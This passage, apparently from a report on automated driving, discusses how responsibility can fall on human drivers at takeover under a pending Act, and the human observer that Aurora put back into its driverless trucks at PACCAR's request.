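This does much to prevent the moral crumple zone while the car is driving. The problem could return at a takeover, because the user becomes responsible again when the time allowed for taking control runs out, even if they haven't understood the situation. Some drivers in experiments needed more than twenty seconds to take control. The Act limits the danger by requiring the car to cope safely if nobody responds, but courts may still have to decide whether a confused person had enough warning. The main rules are not yet in operation. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full system in the second half of 2027.

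### Aurora's observer

Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Less than three weeks later it put a person back in the driver's seat, Axios reported in *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025). Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2025), explained in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that PACCAR, which built the trucks, had requested this "because of certain prototype parts". Urmson was confident that safety did not require it. The observer would not operate the truck, which would still pull over by itself if necessary.

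Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) said instead that the observer could intervene if needed. If PACCAR feared that a prototype part might fail, an observer who was allowed to brake could have helped, so the request may have been about safety after all. An observer who never touched the controls would have been closer to what Crootof and colleagues call a "stand-in", someone whose presence shows that something has been done. That observer would also have been an obvious person to blame after a crash, despite having been told not to drive.

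PACCAR brought about a change in how the trucks operate without taking part in any of their driving decisions. The company still has "no plans to take the driver out at this point in time", its chief executive, Preston Feight, says in Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026). Aurora's next driverless trucks, described in Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026), need nobody in the cab and are built on another manufacturer's tractors.
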